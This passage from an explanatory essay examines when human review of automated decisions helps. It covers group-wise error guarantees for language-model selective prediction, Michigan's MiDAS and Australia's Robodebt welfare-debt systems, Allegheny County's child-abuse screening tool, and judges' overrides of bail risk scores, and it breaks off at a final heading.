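Checking that confidence scores are accurate on average doesn't solve the problem either. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 97 per cent of the claims scored 97 are right. But nine-tenths of those claims might come from a group in which 98.5 per cent are right, and the rest from a group in which only 83.5 per cent are, and the average would still be 97. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) builds such cases and shows that errors in opposite directions cancel at every score, so a test based only on scores cannot find them. The auditor has to include group membership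 in the test.

Some thresholds treat groups more evenly. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict whether pupils will answer questions correctly and refer about a fifth of cases to a person. The models referred between 19 and 22 per cent of cases for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. The share rose with age, from 15–18 per cent in the younger school years to 22–29 per cent in the older ones. These figures do not measure how accurate the models were on the cases they kept, which is where Jones and colleagues found the harm.

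### Guarantees for each group

Recent methods are designed to guarantee a maximum error rate in every group. They build on conformal risk control, which uses cases with known answers to choose a confidence threshold. For each candidate threshold, the procedure counts the errors among the cases the model would decide alone and calculates an upper bound on the error rate, as in the sampling examples above. It then selects the threshold that lets the model decide the most cases while keeping the bound within a fixed limit. The guarantee from conformal risk control applies to the average over all cases, provided that future cases resemble those used to set the threshold.

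In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested such an average guarantee on language models answering multiple-choice questions, with an error budget of 10 per cent. When the mix of question groups changed moderately, the error rate under a single threshold for all questions exceeded the budget in up to 47 per cent of trials.

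The paper's own method arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, then subject areas, then levels of difficulty within each subject. Every group with at least 30 known cases gets its own threshold, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups. The model first applies the threshold of the narrowest group containing the question, then those of the wider groups, and declines to answer if the question meets none of them. The minimum of 30 cases fits a 10 per cent budget, since 3/30 is 10 per cent, but the benefits agency, with a break-even rate of 2.95 per cent, would need at least 100.

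On the easier of two tests, two of the three models never exceeded the budget in 500 trials. Salem and colleagues note that this is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6 per cent. When they removed the levels of difficulty from the tree, violations returned to about 11 per cent, so the protection depended on choosing the right groups. The strict mathematical guarantee applies to the version that splits the known cases between the levels of the tree. The version they recommend for use makes fuller use of the data, but its guarantee is slightly weaker on average and could be much weaker in the worst case.

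With this protection, the two models answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions than they did with a single threshold. For an agency with 100,000 claims a year, that would send another 22,000 to 37,000 to people. The agency would also have to use group membership to route claims, which the law may restrict where the group reflects nationality or another protected trait. The same two models did worse on the harder test. One declined every question, which in a benefits office would mean that people still decided every claim. The other still exceeded the budget slightly in its worst group.

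## Welfare debts in Michigan and Australia: checks removed for everyone at once

Two governments took staff out of decisions about welfare debts without separating the cases where the computer's method worked from those where it did not. Michigan did this in 2013 for accusations of unemployment-benefit fraud, and Australia from 2015 for debts calculated from past earnings. Both relied on income averaging, which treats a total earned over several months as if it had been earned evenly. Both also made claimants prove that they owed nothing.

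### How Michigan's system decided that someone had committed fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013. It used decision trees written by the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. In a 2020 ruling on a lawsuit by five claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, described how the system handled a case:

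1. It compared the wages that employers had reported with the benefits a person had claimed, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper.
3. If no answer arrived in time, it recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even from a claimant who wrote that the mistake was unintentional.
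4. It issued notices demanding the benefits back with a penalty.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment and then intercepted tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

Staff could still make the fraud finding themselves, but the system could now make it without them. In that case, nobody had to contact the claimant and the employer, weigh their explanations or decide whether a false statement was deliberate, which MiDAS had no way to judge.

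A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to let the system recommend decisions and have an examiner review them. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system, but not to agree with it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too harsh on claimants.

Some of the flags came from what the agency called income spreading. If an employer had reported only a quarterly total, the system could divide it equally among the weeks of the quarter. Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received a notice that listed her income as exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The system calculated an overpayment of $362 for each of the 13 weeks, $4,706 in all, and added a penalty of $18,824. She argued that income spreading had caused the accusation,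 and the court found evidence of this in the record, although she had earlier admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

### Silence as proof of fraud

Unlike the agency's previous form, the questionnaire did not set out the facts behind an accusation or warn that failure to reply would lead to a fraud finding. The later notices explained why the agency believed it had overpaid someone, but not why it believed the person had lied. They gave the 30-day limit for appeals without mentioning the right to appeal late for a good reason.

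Many notices also concerned benefits that had ended months or years earlier. The agency posted some of them to online accounts that former claimants had no reason to check, and mailed others to old addresses. A notice mailed to Michelle Davison, another of the five, came back as undeliverable in November 2014. She gave the agency her new address the following month, but it did not send the questionnaire again. By her account, she learned of the accusation when her federal tax refund disappeared.

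Under MiDAS, a missing reply was sufficient evidence of fraud, even though it is weak evidence when the letter may not have arrived. The penalty was twice the overpayment for sums below $500 and four times for larger ones. The agency demanded that Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. The penalty, four-fifths of her debt, depended on the claim that she had acted deliberately, which nobody had established.

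The state had a financial interest in these findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund holding penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

In October 2015 the U.S. Department of Labor rejected this use of silence. Its *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015) made states responsible for gathering the facts and hearing the claimant before establishing an overpayment. If other information conflicted with the claimant's account, the state had to give the claimant a chance to rebut it. The department's later answers to states' questions, *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*,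 added that a state could stop current payments to someone who failed to respond, but could not treat that failure as proof that earlier payments had been wrong.

### What the state found when it looked again

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and then re-examined the old ones. People usually quote an error rate of 93 per cent for findings made by the computer alone and 44 per cent for those where staff had taken part. Both figures are genuine, but they come from different reviews.

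| Review | How the original finding was made | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93 per cent comes from the first batch, in which, according to the Associated Press (2017), the agency overturned 20,965 findings and upheld 1,462. Officials still use it, and the agency's director, Dale (2023), repeated it in a letter to the state auditor. But the agency's final review, published in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered nearly twice as many computer-only findings and reversed 85 per cent of them, so 85 per cent is the proper figure to compare with the 44 per cent.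 If the final figure includes the whole first batch, the reversal rate among the remaining findings was about 74 per cent.

Across both groups the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70 per cent. Claimants had appealed none of these findings and only 4,955 others, about 7 per cent of the total, so the right to appeal left most of the wrong findings in place. Judges had upheld only 8 per cent of the misrepresentation findings that reached them, according to a state audit from early 2016 summarised in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). That low rate was reason enough to check a random sample of the findings that nobody had appealed.

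In most of the reversed cases, the agency still concluded that the claimant had been overpaid, but found no intent to commit fraud. The system was thus better at detecting overpayments than fraud, and the large penalties depended on fraud.

### Why 85 minus 44 does not measure what reviewers add

The error rate was roughly half as high in the group with staff involvement, but that involvement may not explain the difference, because the two groups contained different cases. The agency did not choose at random which cases to refer to an investigator. It had also contacted the claimants in the staff group, according to *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), and that contact may have prevented more errors than the investigator's judgement did.

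The boundary between the groups was also unclear. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 findings that involved staff. By August the number had fallen to 22,589, although the review had grown by more than 12,000 cases. Individual cases were hard to classify. Agency employees opened Cole's two cases, but the computer then moved each from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Kristen Mendyk, another claimant, but they were listed in her file as automatic, and the computer had closed the cases in seconds between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

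A more basic problem is that the review covered only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty. Its figures leave out the wrong flags that investigators caught and dropped, so the catch rate is impossible to calculate. Suppose the computer was wrong in 85 per cent of 1,000 cases, and investigators dropped 732 of the 850 wrong accusations and kept all 150 correct ones. Of the 268 findings left, 44 per cent would be wrong, and the catch rate would be 86 per cent. But if investigators received easier cases, of which only 44 per cent were wrong, and approved every one, the final error rate would be the same and the catch rate would be zero.

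Nearly half of the findings that Michigan staff had been involved in were overturned when they were reviewed again, so that form of staff involvement was not enough.

### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only totals that employers had reported, often for a whole year. The Department of Human Services had long compared these totals with the earnings people declared when they claimed. Before 2015, its officers investigated about 20,000 of the mismatches a year. They asked the person for payslips, obtained them from the employer if necessary, and averaged the reported total across fortnights only as a last resort.

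Robodebt removed the officer's inquiry. The department wrote to up to about 20,000 people a week, asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure for their annual income online. Those who disagreed had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If people did not reply, or accepted the figure without realising how the department would use it, the computer spread the income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. In some cases it also added a 10 per cent recovery fee.

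For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000 in total, and have no work for the other 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work and truthfully reports earning nothing. Averaging turns her income into $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. With a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the computer calculates that she was entitled to only $50 a fortnight. It charges her the $450 difference for each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, or $5,850 in total.

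| Three people who each earned $26,000 | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earned $1,000 every fortnight, claimed all year and declared it | $0 | $0 |
| Worked half the year, claimed only in the other half | $0 | $5,850 |
| Worked half the year, claimed only in that half and hid the earnings | $6,500 | $5,850 |

The calculation is exact for the steady earner and wrong by thousands of dollars for the honest seasonal worker, and it slightly underestimates what the cheat owes. Students with holiday jobs, casual workers and people who moved in and out of employment were all in the segment where the calculation failed. The matching also selected innocent people from that segment in particular. The honest steady earner had declared $26,000 to the department, which matched the tax record. The seasonal worker had correctly declared nothing, which did not match the $26,000 in the tax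 record.

### The Royal Commission and the repayments

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, but the proposal ministers considered in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no change in the law was necessary. The commission also heard evidence about people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Its 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body empowered to monitor and audit them.

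Individual challenges had exposed the problem much earlier. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an averaged figure did not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a published ruling, but the department did not appeal. It kept relying on averages alone until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, a former student, was invalid.

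The government announced refunds of A$721 million in May 2020. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement in the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* that added A$112 million in compensation. Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. After the Royal Commission's findings, the claimants' lawyers sought more, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

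The sums in Michigan were smaller. By 2019 the state had refunded more than $20.8 million and was still looking for about 500 people it owed money, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. A $20 million settlement followed, nearly nine years after the false accusations, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

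### Was the rule at fault, or the missing reviewers?

Defenders of automation can argue that a person applying the same rules would have made the same mistakes. The companies that built and managed MiDAS made a version of this argument in court, calling automatic adjudication a "myth" and maintaining that human examiners had decided most of the claimants' cases. The court's answer partly supports the argument about rules, because it found that the agency's decision trees, whether applied by a computer or an employee, required a fraud finding whenever a claimant failed to reply.

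The interim review of the staff group also supports it. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency attributed 72 per cent of the reversals to its practice of averaging wages over a quarter. Without those cases, about 1,900 of the remaining 9,500 findings would still have been wrong, or 20 per cent instead of 47.5. Most of the errors that got past staff therefore came from a practice the agency had instructed them to follow. Faulty data may also have contributed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a data import fault that left MiDAS without some of the information it needed.

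The defence that the averaging rule was at fault, rather than the removal of reviewers, is weaker for Australia. The old procedure also allowed averaging, but the officers' main task was to make it unnecessary by first trying to get the payslips. Removing that inquiry turned averaging from a fallback into the ordinary method. The officers had been supplying a fact that the computer lacked, like a physician who knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions.

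Staff also helped to end Michigan's system. The agency's director ordered it switched off after employees told her that it was finding fraud too often, according to a later ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. By then it had been running for 22 months. The same ruling records that Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded". Like the Australian lawyers, he objected to the rule but had no count of how often it produced a wrong result.

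The U.S. Department of Labor restored reviewers and also changed the rules. Restoring reviewers alone would have achieved little. The Department prohibited all automated fraud findings, because they require a judgement about credibility and intent. It allowed a computer to establish an ordinary overpayment if the claimant had not replied to proper notice and the employer's information showed how much the claimant had been overpaid in a given week. A quarterly total alone was no longer enough. States could still average over a pay period of up to a month, but only after trying again to get weekly figures and giving the claimant a chance to object.

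### What a small audit sample would have shown

It takes about a hundred error-free cases to clear a segment at the break-even rate used earlier, but far fewer to expose a system as bad as MiDAS. With a true error rate of 85 per cent, about 17 of 20 randomly sampled computer-only fraud findings would be wrong. Finding 17 errors would put the true rate between roughly 62 and 97 per cent. The chance that at least half of the findings would be correct is less than one in a thousand, so a sample of 20 would have shown that the system had to stop, without dividing the cases into segments.

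Checking findings by segment would have shown the agency what to repair. It could have drawn 20 findings based on a missing reply, 20 based on a questionnaire answer and 20 based on averaged wages, and had staff contact the claimant and the employer in each case. Those 60 investigations would have been about a thousandth of the number it later had to reopen. By the cost formula, with the same assumed catch rate and losses as before, reviewing each computer-only finding in advance would have been worth about $250, even excluding penalties.

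In Australia a pooled sample could have been more reassuring, because some averaged debts were roughly right. The department could have used the fortnightly reports it already held to separate people with steady earnings from those with gaps. Even if only one in five debts had been wrong among people with gaps, a sample of 20 from that segment would have had a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one error, and one clear case like the seasonal worker's is enough to show how the calculation fails.

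But the auditors would have needed the payslips. An auditor who checked only whether the computer had followed its instructions would have divided $26,000 by 26, got $1,000 and recorded the debt as correct.

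## Child-abuse hotline screening in Pennsylvania: workers who overrode wrong scores

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have a better record as reviewers than Michigan's fraud examiners. When a technical fault gave them wrong risk scores for 17 months, their decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the ones on their screens. Unlike the Michigan examiners, they didn't have to treat the computer's output as proof, and they could read each family's records themselves.

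### What the score predicts and who sees it

People call the county's hotline when they think a child is in danger. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation that meets the legal definition of abuse. The other reports mostly allege neglect, and staff decide whether to investigate or close them. They make more than 80 such decisions a day (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

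Since August 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on county records about child protection, courts, jail and behavioural health. The first version estimated the chance that someone would report each child again within two years if the county closed the report, and the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The tool turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest score in the household. If any child's foster-care score reached 18, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could still close the report by documenting a reason.

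A call worker gathers the facts, assesses the danger and recommends a decision before running the tool, so the score cannot influence that first judgement. A supervisor then reads the report with the score and makes the final decision. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score. Families cannot see their scores either, according to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center.

### Seventeen months of wrong scores

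From August 2016 to December 2017, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so a child with many earlier reports could appear to have none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the displayed score and the workers' decision. They used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 that staff could choose to investigate or close. If workers had just followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not that score was correct.

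| Reports after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| Correctly calculated score made investigation "mandatory", whatever the screen showed | 71% |
| Screen showed "mandatory" | 66% |
| Screen showed "mandatory" only because of the fault | 57% |

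Workers were very good at disregarding scores that were too low. When a report should have been marked for mandatory investigation, they investigated it about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. The investigators, who hadn't seen any score, tended to agree with their decisions. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11–15, the county provided services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, but in only 15 per cent of the others.

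Scores that were too high misled workers more often than scores that were too low. Workers closed 43 per cent of the reports labelled "mandatory" only because of the fault, compared with 29 per cent of those labelled correctly. Below the mandatory range, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports correctly given the same scores. This may be partly because closing a mandatory report required a supervisor's approval, while investigating a low-scoring one did not. Workers may also have preferred making an unnecessary visit to missing a child at risk.

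The workers still took the tool into account. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but it chose different reports to investigate. Workers investigated 71 per cent of the reports that scored as mandatory, up from 58 per cent of those that would have scored that way before the tool existed.

### What the fault can and cannot prove

The fault acted as an accidental planted-error test. Deliberately attaching false scores to live reports about children in danger would be unethical, but here the errors occurred in ordinary work. Because the fault changed the score on the screen without changing anything about the family, it serves as a natural experiment on reviewers.

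The wrong scores were not randomly assigned, however. A false zero can only affect a family that has something on record, so many of the underestimated reports also gave workers plenty of history to read. The results show that workers used those records, but not that they noticed a score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. They also warn that these workers had learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and that newer colleagues might rely on it more.

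Some of the county records used to reconstruct the correct scores had also changed since the original call, for instance because staff had identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation added damaging information, the recalculated score would rise in cases that workers had chosen to investigate, making the workers look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that these changes affected scores less than the false zeros did.

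The fault also involved only one kind of failure, in which the model received bad data. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and this experiment provides little evidence about whether workers can recognise one.

### If the tool had decided alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more and closing the rest. It used corrected scores, so the scoring fault did not count against the tool. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors, including faulty identification numbers for some children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with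 new data.

| Measure | Tool alone, original data | Workers with tool, original data | Tool alone, new data | Workers with tool, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children investigated | 71.0% | 61.8% | 67.9% | 50.2% |
| White children investigated | 51.0% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 43.1% |
| Racial gap in investigations (points) | 20 | 9 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Overall accuracy | 51.0% | 46.5% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
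| Racial gap in accuracy (points) | 13.5 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 5.8 |

The racial gap barely depends on the data used, but it depends somewhat on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose a cut-off of 15 partly because the tool would then select about as many children for investigation as the workers did. In the new data, however, it would select 58 per cent of children, while the workers investigated about 47 per cent. A much stricter policy of investigating only the reports labelled mandatory would still have produced a larger gap than the workers' decisions did. The county would have investigated 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

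In 2021, the researchers observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors to find out what workers knew that the score didn't reflect. Workers said the score gave too little weight to the allegation itself. One report alleged that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental-health medicine. The tool recommended closing the report, but the caseworker wanted an investigation because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before. Another report scored 20, the maximum, because the family had a long history with the county and had used public behavioural-health services more than 50 times. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation.

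Nine of the 13 said the tool overrated the risk in families with long public records and underrated it in families without them. If a family pays for private therapy, for example, the county has no record of it. Black families in the county have more contact with public agencies on average, so correcting for differences in public records would narrow the racial gap even if the worker never thought about race. Five caseworkers said they also considered racial bias in who gets reported.

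These accounts are plausible, but they don't prove what caused the smaller gap. The interviews took place three years after the last decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers had also shown participants the racial figures before asking them to comment.

### Did workers give up accuracy for parity?

The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original figures, but the workers were 2 points more accurate in the new data. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither result settles which is more accurate.

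The measure is weak. It counts an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or if someone reported the child again within two months, and a closed report as correct if neither happened. An investigation that leads to help for the family can therefore count as a mistake. The workers' decisions also affect the outcomes, because a child is more likely to enter foster care after an investigation. A coin toss would score 50 per cent, about the same as both the tool and the workers.

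A before-and-after comparison gives better evidence that parity did not come at the children's expense. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. After the tool arrived, the racial gap in investigations shrank by 3.3 points from 10.9. Both kinds of error became less common:

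| Share of all neglect reports | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child entered foster care within six months: white | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| Closed, but a child entered foster care within six months: Black | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed: white | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed: Black | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool, and other changes in the county could explain part of the improvement. Their result is still compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding. The tool narrowed the gap in workers' decisions, and that gap was also smaller than the one the tool would have produced alone.

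### Removal is not the same as abuse

The current model predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home, although the county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. The two can differ a great deal, since a child whose abuse nobody discovers will not be removed, and removal also depends on how the agency and the court behave.

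The county argues in its defence that a child's removal from home indicates a safety problem serious enough to persuade a judge. It also points out that investigators cannot see the score, so a high score cannot directly influence what they find. But the score influences whether an investigation takes place, and removal is much less likely without one.

Injuries are a more independent measure. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in Larimer County, Colorado, in which giving workers access to a similar score reduced the number of children admitted to hospital with injuries. This result supports showing workers the score, but we can't tell from it whether their overrides were right.

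### Could Allegheny be unusual?

Allegheny County has linked records from many agencies, and at least two people consider each report. An office where one hurried worker sees only a score might do much worse. Some of Allegheny's screeners told researchers they felt pressure to follow the tool, and the county acknowledges this.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), which used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, also found disagreement with such scores. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle and rarely changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed, they said the algorithm lacked context and relied too much on history, much like the Allegheny workers. But frequent overrides don't necessarily improve decisions, and judges' overrides of bail scores have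 sometimes widened racial gaps.

### Changes up to 2026

Allegheny still uses the tool. Later versions predict only a child's removal from home, because a second report can reflect many things besides serious abuse. The county stopped using public-benefit records as an input in late 2018 and introduced a "low-risk" label, which makes closing the report the default. The label initially covered reports with scores below 11 and no child under 12, about 4 per cent of the total. By 2024 it covered reports with scores up to 12 and no child under seven.

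Supervisors can override this default and regularly do. But it applies to low scores, where the earlier workers, who had no such default, were best at catching mistakes. The county should test again whether staff catch scores that are too low. It has said it plans to give call workers feedback on their overrides.

The federal government has both investigated and funded the use of predictive tools in child welfare. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an investigation by an advocacy group critical of these tools, reports that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into Allegheny's tool had been open since 2022 without public findings. It also describes a $6 million federal programme to help child-welfare agencies pilot predictive tools, including for hotline calls.

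Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties adopted models similar to Allegheny County's. According to Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026), Illinois dropped a commercial tool in 2017 after it gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90 per cent chance of death or serious injury but did not flag children whose deaths later made the news. Oregon abandoned its hotline tool after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's.

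### What a pooled comparison would have hidden

Workers may have been right about many children the tool got wrong, even though their overall accuracy in the new data was only 2 points higher (50.4 per cent against 48.4 per cent). In the original data, the two reached different decisions on more than a third of children. If that was also true of the new data, workers were right and the tool wrong for about 19 children in every 100, while the tool was right and workers wrong for about 17, which leaves the 2-point difference.

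Workers were also much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high, a difference that can't be seen in the pooled figures. The case for keeping human review is therefore strongest for low-scoring reports about families with long records, because without it a database fault could leave a child in danger with no visit.

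## Bail decisions in US courts: whether judges' overrides help

American judges who set bail also see a risk score and can override it, but their overrides have a worse record than those of Allegheny's hotline workers. In one large city, about nine judges in ten did worse than the risk tool would have done alone. In a Wisconsin trial, however, researchers found that the tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge. Researchers in both places had to work around not knowing what detained defendants would have done if released.

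### How the tool recommends and the judge decides

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can leave jail before trial, and on what terms. The judge can accept a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require bail money or order detention. The aim is to set the lightest terms that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe.

Many courts give the judge a prediction. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 counties use, adds up points for nine facts, mostly about the defendant's criminal history. It uses age but not race or sex. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A separate formula turns these into a recommendation, which depends partly on how much risk the county will tolerate. Two counties could therefore give opposite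 recommendations for the same defendant.

Judges can depart from the tool's recommendations, and often do. From 2011 Kentucky recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The release rate in this group rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 per cent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

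A judge can make a mistake by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a new crime, or by detaining someone who would have done neither. Researchers call a missed court date or a new arrest "pretrial misconduct". Courts record misconduct after release, and the news sometimes reports it, but there is no record of how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

### The missing outcomes

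No investigation can establish what a person in jail would have done outside it. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's own decisions select which outcomes ("labels") anyone can see. Benefit decisions are easier to check, because an auditor who doubts one can obtain the payslips.

In an invented example, a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those released, or 15 per cent, commit misconduct. A tool would also release 800, but not quite the same people.

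| Group | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both release | 700 | 84 |
| Judge releases, tool would detain | 100 | 36 |
| Judge detains, tool would release | 100 | unknown |
| Judge and tool both detain | 100 | unknown |

The tool would release 800 people, but the judge detained 100 of them, so whether those 100 would have committed misconduct is unknown. Of the other 700, 84 (12 per cent) did. An analyst who counts only those 700 will conclude that the tool does better than the judge. If the judge had good reasons to detain the 100, and 50 of them would have committed misconduct, the tool's rate would be nearly 17 per cent. If only 15 would have, it would be about 12 per cent. The tool does better than this judge only if the number is below 36, and the analyst cannot tell from the judge's own cases whether it is.

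Other judges' cases can help if the court assigns judges roughly at random, for instance by rotating shifts, because each judge then sees similar defendants on average. Suppose a more lenient colleague hears another 1,000 cases, and the tool would release 800 of the defendants. She releases 790 of those 800, and 103 commit misconduct. Even if the ten she detained would all have done so too, the tool's misconduct rate would be about 14 per cent, below the stricter judge's 15. Often no judge is this lenient, so researchers have to extend the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if everyone went free, which makes the answer less certain.

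Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used bail cases from New York City to produce the best-known estimate of how much an algorithm could improve bail decisions. In their simulations, a machine-learning model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. It could also reduce racial disparities. As one check, they took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the model choose which of them to detain until its overall detention rate matched that of stricter judges.

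Those gains assume that the model makes the decision. Courts have mostly adopted such tools as advice, with much smaller effects. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges' overrides help, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for about 16 per cent of defendants and release, sometimes with check-ins, for the rest. Judges released 54 per cent of the people the tool recommended detaining, and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

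A judge may override the tool simply because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To remove this effect, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. They filled in the missing outcomes from other judges' cases, as in the example above. Since the number released was the same, any difference in misconduct came from which defendants the judge released.

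On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. The 69 per cent figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 points.

The averages also suggest that judges did worse than chance. Among the people whom judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if judges had released everyone, which implies that only about 9 per cent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. That last figure is rough and could be anywhere from zero to about 20 per cent, but it gives no sign that the judges were detaining the riskier people.

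The share of judges who did worse than the tool depends on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which can't be observed. It would be 98 per cent if all of them would have behaved well, and zero if all of them would have committed misconduct. Random assignment narrows this range a great deal. In a more cautious version of the analysis, which extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse. The result was also similar when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges don't seem to have been just concentrating on the worst crimes. They published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

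### What the better judges did differently

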